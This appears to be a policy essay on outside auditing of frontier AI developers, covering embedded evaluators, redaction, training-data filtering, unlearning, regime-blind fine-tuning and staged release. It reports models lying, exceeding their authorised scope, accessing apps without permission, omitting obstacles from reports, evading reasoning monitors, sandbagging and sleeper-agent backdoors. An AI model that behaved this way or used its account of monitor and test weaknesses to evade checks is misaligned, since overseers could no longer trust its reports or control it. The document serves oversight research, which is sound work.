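The best evidence on independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and the plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

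For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

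Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The researchers introduced the main changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

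AI developers mostly choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, and Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts consider this a threat to independence. Payment arrangements vary. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an AP report published by KSL, METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers. Developers do give it access and free tokens for its research. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

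Accenture will assess Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture could therefore lose far more than the audit fee if its report is unfavourable.

Evaluators that refuse fees still have an incentive not to offend developers, because they may lose access to the next model, and that access makes their work valuable. The nonprofits also need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a workable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

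Random assignment would be difficult to copy, because few organisations can audit a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) and some specialise. Having a second team repeat part of an audit is easier. Suppose an auditor runs 40 tests and misreports five. If the second team repeats ten of the 40, chosen at random, it has a 78% chance of repeating at least one of the five. This works for tests with a clear result, like an emissions reading, but two honest auditors can still disagree about whether a model's reasoning reveals an intention to deceive.

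### Who decides what the public reads

METR published its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post. Readers can't know what the post would have contained without that requirement.

If a developer can block publication, the favourable reports it releases are weaker evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a safe model always passes an audit while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. After one published pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 2.2%. But suppose the developer can commission up to five audits, with statistically independent results, and publish only a pass. An unsafe model then has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and a published pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 7%. If developers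 had to announce every audit when it began, readers could see which reports were never published.

Developers do have reasons to keep some information private. Details of a weapons test could help an attacker, and details of a training method could help a competitor. The usual compromise is redaction, in which the auditor publishes its conclusions and the developer removes specified material. How much this costs the reader depends on four things:

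- whether the parties define the permitted categories in advance;
- whether the auditor may disclose that the developer removed something;
- whether the auditor may explain how much its conclusions depend on the missing material;
- whether someone outside the developer's management receives the full version.

Shortly before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks told Reuters that the company had since become more open. Another said the main difficulty was that the information companies guard most closely is often relevant to a model's risks.

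### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called on developers to use several independent organisations that the developers neither own nor do other significant business with. They wanted evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, control over their own reports and direct contact with the board. They also said that redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and individual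 privacy. Finally, they asked for protection against retaliation, including funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
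| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Much the same rights as the middle tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is the only organisation in the highest tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

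Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The Forum's signatories accept exceptions for customer and other third-party data, so excluding architecture goes further than their conditions allow. Anthropic is worried about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

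OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitoring is planned | Saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
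| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment is intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff. This is much more than API access, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read selected internal tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

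The pilots differ most from Anthropic's arrangement in their rules on contact with staff. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

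The confirmation rule offers some protection against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence least likely to appear in documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar point in an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio published as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages.

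OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

The pilots also restrict publication more than the Forum's signatories would like. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an outsider would learn there. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Otherwise it keeps editorial control, and it may disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions. It will give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which doesn't manage the company.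 Apollo's terms let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The article quotes OpenAI's footnote that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October, when METR asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee would have. Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices and welcomes the pilots, but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise. He compares Goodfire's part to contract work.

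A dispute at OpenAI also raised the question of retaliation. In October the company fired three employees, who a spokesperson said had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the July attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but employees who believe Balesni may tell auditors less even if he is wrong. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, and an audit that relies on interviews needs similar protection for the people it interviews.

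### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

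The main problem was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on their answers because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule anything out. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had picked them at random from a large staff, up to 17% of that staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence limit.

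If the auditor had reported only that the conclusion was right, Anthropic might have used the same weak method for a more dangerous model. METR also published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends the first, without which readers wouldn't learn what it had found wrong.

METR's largest review appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That amounts to nearly 140 person-days, whereas three people could spend at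 most 18 on site at OpenAI after the July attack.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

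Deep access changed METR's figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included unreleased models. Access also let METR discount informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and a person can speed up without the company speeding up as much.

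METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below double, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement may have been literally correct, but METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which no test of a model could have revealed.

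Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed it to remove any non-public information, which is a broader right than it has over the six embedded evaluators. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose that they relied on redacted material. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress. METR had seen no major obstacle in the next 12 months. Other experts would want to check that finding, because METR has little confidence in it and changed its view of possible obstacles several times during the work.

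Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. This is a serious reason to withhold technical details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second outside team, which could work under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it reached the same conclusion.

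The redactions are a bigger problem because the evidence is ambiguous. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret it. Readers who cannot see the redacted material therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence, as well as its honesty in reporting it. One reason to trust that judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding went against its earlier view.

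### Which laws require audits

Almost all of these arrangements are voluntary. In the accord signed at the White House in September 2026, AI executives promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but did not accept a legal duty to do so.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point, because it requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to outside evaluation of their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they search early and find no qualified evaluator.

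### Too few people for the material

Anthropic compares its six embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

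A rough calculation supports him. Six people reading full-time for four months, at ten minutes per transcript, would get through about 24,500 transcripts. If they drew these at random, recognised every offence and found none, they could be 95% confident that offences occur in fewer than about 1 in 8,000 transcripts. They would have no time left for interviews, experiments or training records, and a developer's agents can produce more than 24,500 transcripts in a day.

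Auditors therefore hand much of the reading to AI, which brings back the original problem. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the July attack, wrote afterwards that the output of the AI agents used for analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A model made by the developer under investigation might also miss the same things the developer missed. An auditor can use models from several developers, plant known offences among the transcripts, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the models cleared.

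An auditor with more staff would still depend on the developer. An auditor can verify that a document supports a claim but often can't verify that no other document contradicts it. It can test the version of the system it receives but may not know whether customers get the same one. A review that takes many of the developer's statements on trust can work well if the developer is honest but fail if the developer wants to deceive the auditor. Interviews help if employees can speak in private, because they give the auditor more ways to learn a concealed fact.

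The auditor's own secrecy can also do harm. To keep information from leaking, METR separates its embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so those colleagues can't catch the team's mistakes.

### Keeping the tests and the model secret

When an auditor runs private test items through a developer's API, the items go to the developer's servers. The developer could keep them and train on them, perhaps by accident. The next model would then do well on those items without being any safer. The auditor can ask the developer not to store the prompts, but usually can't check. A more reliable precaution is to hold back a random half of the items. If the next model does much better on the half already used than on the half held back, the used items have probably leaked.

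The developer, in turn, worries that an auditor given the weights could copy the model. *Mutual privacy* means the auditor can test the model without either side revealing its secret to the other. One way to achieve this is to use a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

Both sides agree on a program that runs the test items on the model and releases only certain results, such as the share of correct answers. The chip then produces a signed cryptographic fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program before sending its encrypted material and the key to unlock it. The program runs the test inside the enclave, releases the agreed results and erases the rest.

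Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. The auditor also has to know that the developer supplied the right model. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the weights in advance and let the auditor check that the servers that customers use run weights with the same fingerprint. This check is harder if the developer updates the model often or surrounds it with other software.

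Enclaves suit tests with fixed items and a numerical result. They are less useful for open-ended investigations, in which a suspicious answer prompts a new question. Both sides may have to approve another program for each new question, and any details the auditor learns are details the developer has revealed. The teams that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' experiment needed the freedom to follow leads through the weights and training data.

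## Capability restrictions: limiting what a system can learn and do

Even a long audit can leave a developer unsure how its model behaves when nobody is testing it. The developer can then restrict what the model learns about its overseers, which narrows the gap between how well the model understands them and how well they understand it. The developer can also restrict what the model can do, which leaves that gap open but reduces the harm if the overseers have misjudged the model.

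Failures are easier to notice in restrictions on what a model can do than in restrictions on what it can learn. A model that gets round a network block often leaves traces in the logs. If a filter misses a description of a test, the model may get better at recognising that test, and the overseers may go on trusting the results.

### Filtering the training data

Models learn about tests partly from text, so a developer can remove test items, papers on evaluation methods and incident reports from the training data before training starts. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, points out that future models will otherwise train on detailed accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face, though he is unsure how much these would help a misaligned model. He has begun measuring how much AI safety writing common training datasets contain, and hopes to train models without it.

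The best measurements of filtering come from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. Their full filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents are not flagged and stay in the training data. A small classifier then scores the flagged documents and removes those above a threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

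The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

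The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 training steps. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. By comparison, safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This attack took only 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily run it for longer, but they expect good data to be harder to get than computing time.

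Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt, because a model can read and use a fact it has never learned. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstract along with the question, the filtered models did well.

Knowledge about tests may be harder to filter from training data than knowledge about biology. The word "pathogen" is rare outside biology, but "test", "score" and "sandbox" appear throughout ordinary writing about software, so a word list would remove far too much. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

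Filtering training data should do more to protect particular tests than to reduce evaluation awareness in general. It can target precise facts, such as the design of a particular scorer, but a model could still learn from exam papers, detective stories or its own training to suspect that a tidy, high-stakes task is a test. Filtering also does nothing about documents that an agent can look up while it works, such as the paper on ExploitGym.

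### Marker strings

Test designers can make filtering easier by adding a marker string to their documents. This is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, and developers agree to discard any document that contains it. Searching for an exact string takes little compute and produces almost no false alarms. Outsiders can also use the string as a partial check on whether a model trained on the documents. If the model can complete the string from its first few characters, the string was almost certainly in its training data. Failing to complete it doesn't rule out training on the documents, because the developer may have deleted the string and kept the text.

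A filter that looks for a marker removes only the copies that carry it. Suppose 1,000 pages describe a test, 900 of them carry the marker, and each page has led to three summaries, news stories or translations that don't. The filter would then remove 900 of the 4,000 pages. The developer needs a classifier to find the other 3,100, and can train it on the marked pages.

### Unlearning

When a model already has the unwanted knowledge, a developer can try to remove it with further training, called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains the model to keep its original activations on harmless text but to produce activations at right angles to the original ones on text about the unwanted subject. This is meant to disrupt how the model processes that text.

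Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary questions, and it also stopped models from using an answer supplied in the prompt. But further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models were unaffected. Developers who use unlearning to remove knowledge about tests should therefore check for that knowledge after each further round of training, which could accidentally restore it. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but every defence failed when the researchers both trained a model on the subject and put the answer in the prompt.

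The researchers also tried teaching models false biology by mixing rewritten papers into the training data. This did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text about biology made the subject familiar. Developers who planted false descriptions of their tests might have the same problem.

### Hiding dates, names and the written reasoning

Some cues about whether a model is being tested reach it only when it starts a task. Suppose a model's training data ends in March and its developer usually releases models in September. A date in June then suggests a test before release, while a date in the following January suggests real use. The developer can leave the date out, or show the same rounded date in both tests and real use. Software can also replace a customer's name with an invented one before the model reads the request, then restore the real name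 in the answer. If tests go through the same software, an invented name no longer indicates a test.

A model may still infer the date from a news item or a program's version number. For tasks that need the date, such as booking a meeting, the developer can supply it through a tool that only those tasks can use.

A model can also learn about its overseers from the scores it gets in training. Grading its written reasoning may only teach it to hide its plans, so developers can show the grader just the final answer and keep the reasoning for monitors that have no influence on training. But developers then can't directly train away any misconduct those monitors find. Even with this separation, training a model to give innocent-looking answers may make its reasoning look more innocent too, because the same weights produce both.

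Monitoring of written reasoning is already getting less reliable. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026) evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognizing when it is being evaluated. A model with more control over what it writes could evade monitors even if nobody had graded its reasoning, so the results do not mean that anybody did. thezvi sees no plan at OpenAI to fix the problem and expects the monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, though he thinks it can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

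### Training a model to ignore the signal

A developer who can't remove a cue can try to stop the model from using it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes doing this through regime-blind fine-tuning, where the two regimes are testing and real use. The method relies on a bound similar to the one linking cues to behaviour, since a model can behave differently in two settings only if it can tell them apart. Unlike temporary steering, it changes the model's weights.

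It sets two networks against each other. A probe reads the activations in the model's last layer and learns to identify the regime. Meanwhile, the model learns to do its task in a way that makes the probe fail. Its training minimises

*L*_task − *λL*_probe,

where *L*_task is the model's error on the task, *L*_probe is the probe's error, and *λ* sets the strength of the pressure. Suppose the two errors are 0.40 and 0.20 and *λ* is 0.5, which gives a total of 0.30. If the model blurs the difference until the probe can only guess, the probe's error rises to 0.69. The total then falls to about 0.15 even if the task error has risen to 0.50, so training favours the change.

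Santos-Grueiro tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three kinds of misbehaviour, each triggered by a cue. In the first, the model agreed with a false scientific claim when the prompt described a flat-earther, but not when it described a scientist. In the second, the "sleeper agent", it wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. In the third, it revealed a memorised secret when told that debug mode was on. He raised the strength gradually from zero and watched the behaviour and the probe.

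| Misbehaviour | Model | When it stopped | Could the probe still read the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | Qwen | Only at a strength of about 1.0 | No, from about 0.5 |
| Agreeing with a false claim | Llama | Near 0.375, then it returned | Yes, until the strength was much higher |
| Insecure code | Qwen | Never, up to 1.0 | Yes, throughout |
| Insecure code | Llama | Between about 0.56 and 0.75, then it returned | Unclear, as the paper's accounts differ |
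| Leaking a secret | Qwen | At about 0.83 | No, from the same point |
| Leaking a secret | Llama | Between about 0.44 and 0.63; it returned, then stopped again | Its accuracy went up and down |

The leak in Qwen fits the theory best, because the misbehaviour and the signal disappeared together with no measured loss of usefulness. Llama stopped agreeing with the false claim while the probe could still detect the cue, and under stronger pressure Llama started agreeing again. Santos-Grueiro thinks strong pressure can make a model encode the cue in another form or place.

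The probe was a poor guide to behaviour. At strengths between about 0.5 and 1.0, it detected almost no trace of the persona in Qwen, yet the model still agreed with the false claim. An assessor should test behaviour at the strength the developer has chosen, and should use a fresh probe because the original has shaped the model.

The sharp transitions may partly reflect how Santos-Grueiro measured misbehaviour. He used one fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and had the model answer deterministically, so the measured rate could only be 0% or 100%. The exact strengths also deserve little weight. In the abstract he calls the strength needed to stop the false agreement moderate, but he reports about 1.0 for Qwen and lists 0.06 in the follow-up check at a fixed strength.

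None of the three cues was a real sign of testing, and the training examples were labelled with the same cue that the experiment later tested. Developers often don't know which cues give their tests away. They could label whole transcripts as tests or real use instead, but the probe might then learn differences in subject matter that the model needs for its work. If the method did work, the model would behave the same in tests and in real use, which could mean behaving badly in both, though overseers would at least see the bad behaviour.

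### Limits on tools, network access and memory

Overseers who don't understand a model can still control what it can reach. They can give it a short list of tools, let it read files but not change them, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. The safest default for network access is to block everything and route exceptions through one gateway that records each request. Clearing the model's memory between tasks stops it from carrying out a plan in small steps or learning when reviewers look. Copies that run side by side need separate storage for the same reasons.

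The value of capability restrictions depends mostly on how often they fail. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a day and sabotages one in 10,000, or ten a day. If it works directly on live systems, each act of sabotage costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million a day. If it works on a sealed copy and people check the results before using them, each act costs $1,000, for a total of $10,000 a day. But if the agent escapes the sealed copy in 1% of its sabotage attempts and then does the full damage, the expected daily cost is about $110,000, and escapes account for more than 90% of it.

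In 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This removes one way for a model to escape, but a model trained without the live web may be worse at using it, or may behave there in ways nobody has seen.

### Staged release and GPT-6 Astra

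In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to everyone else later. Suppose a model will handle 50 million conversations a day and has a fault that harms one user in 100,000. The developer needs ten reports to recognise the fault and another two days to withdraw the model. After a full release, the ten reports arrive within half an hour, but the fault harms about 1,000 more people before the model is withdrawn. If the first stage has 1% of the traffic, the reports take two days to arrive and the fault harms about 20 people in total.

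Staged release works only if the early users resemble the later ones. A stage limited to vetted companies will reveal little about how criminals would use the model, and a model that can detect which stage it is in could wait until a later one to misbehave. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. It had already warned that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Given the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra had found such flaws in a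 browser and an operating system's core and built working attacks.

Two days later, a limited set of organisations got access, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A first stage that short can reveal only common faults. The restrictions on what Astra would do were more substantial. The public version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing a working attack on a known flaw. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI planned to give vetted specialists a less restricted version for defensive work through its Daybreak programme.

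Refusals of this kind limit what users can get from a model. They offer much less protection against a model that acts on its own initiative, because it can still carry out attacks. On that risk, OpenAI pointed to a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. However, the UK's AISI recorded out-of-scope attacks by Astra in simulated exercises, so OpenAI's result can't be generalised to Astra's behaviour outside that test.

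### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it had improved in other ways, such as avoiding tasks less often (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*). Press accounts based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting also describe more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model accessed apps without permission.

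Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on security requests.

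The new models' behaviour is harder to judge. OpenAI found them similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave obstacles they had met out of reports on their work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1, though it may be milder. OpenAI has said it is investigating the cause. An outsider would need the rate of this fault in GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tasks to judge whether the company kept to its own standard.

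Withholding a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from using it. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" level for helping to improve AI systems, so internal use carries risks too. Before expanding that use, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. thezvi calls such steps "not nothing" but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

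### What restrictions cost

Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to use a model, including security defenders. OpenAI admits that its November limits hinder some legitimate research on security flaws. The GPT-6.2 models are more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI says they are less useful for the security work they still permit.

Safety researchers have run into similar limits. O'Brien writes that safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, meant to restrict help with AI development, have begun to flag parts of his work on safer training data, such as analysing how efficiently his processors run. When that happens, he has to use a weaker model, though he can't yet tell how much this slows him down.

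Developers also lose sales and time to competitors. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its own developer conference, which suggests the decision was costly. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. Bloomberg describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers. A company in that position has strong reasons to read ambiguous results favourably, though this doesn't show that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 too early.

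Hiding test methods from models also hides them from outside researchers, unless those researchers can get access on request, as they can for the documents behind the biology test. A model that knows nothing about safety research is also a poor assistant for safety researchers. However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a trusted researcher can supply the relevant papers there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for biology, in which only trusted users' models could search a restricted database.

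### What restrictions miss

A capable model may work out what a filter removed. A commenter on O'Brien's page argues that a model that had never read about bombs could still reconstruct how to build one from general physics and chemistry. Developers could prevent this only by weakening the model's general knowledge or reasoning. Similarly, a model that has read nothing about evaluations can conclude that its developer probably tests it if it understands software and knows that companies check their products. It would have more trouble guessing the details of a particular scorer, as the July agents did.

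O'Brien now thinks his 2025 paper overstated how well filtering works. He and his colleagues had argued that an attacker would gain little by giving a model dangerous documents, because the attacker could simply read them. He says this argument was based too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, AI agents were speeding up his programming enormously even though he already knew how to program, and an attacker with the right documents might gain as much.

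His co-author Stephen Casper was more positive when the paper came out, saying in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The experiments support a weaker claim, since further training raised the filtered models' scores.

Developers also base limits on measured abilities, but measurements can understate what a model can do. If a developer restricts any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking exercises, a model that could solve 60% can avoid the restriction by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and solving only 40%. The developer can lower the threshold, try harder to bring out the model's full ability, or act before it is certain, as OpenAI did when it warned that Astra might reach the Critical level. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly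 on some biology tests and worries about sandbagging. A small drop has many possible causes, but a developer shouldn't relax a limit because scores fell.

### Whether poor understanding justifies a limit

Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, argued for narrower systems at a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026. She asked why developers need to train models on "everything in the world", and suggested that the public sector could use models built for specific tasks, which would be easier to contain. One commenter on O'Brien's page would remove all programming from the training data to make escape harder, but sees no realistic way to persuade developers to do this because coding earns them so much money. OpenAI accepts a limited form of the argument. It withheld GPT-6.1 and said it would slow development again if it could not guarantee enough control.

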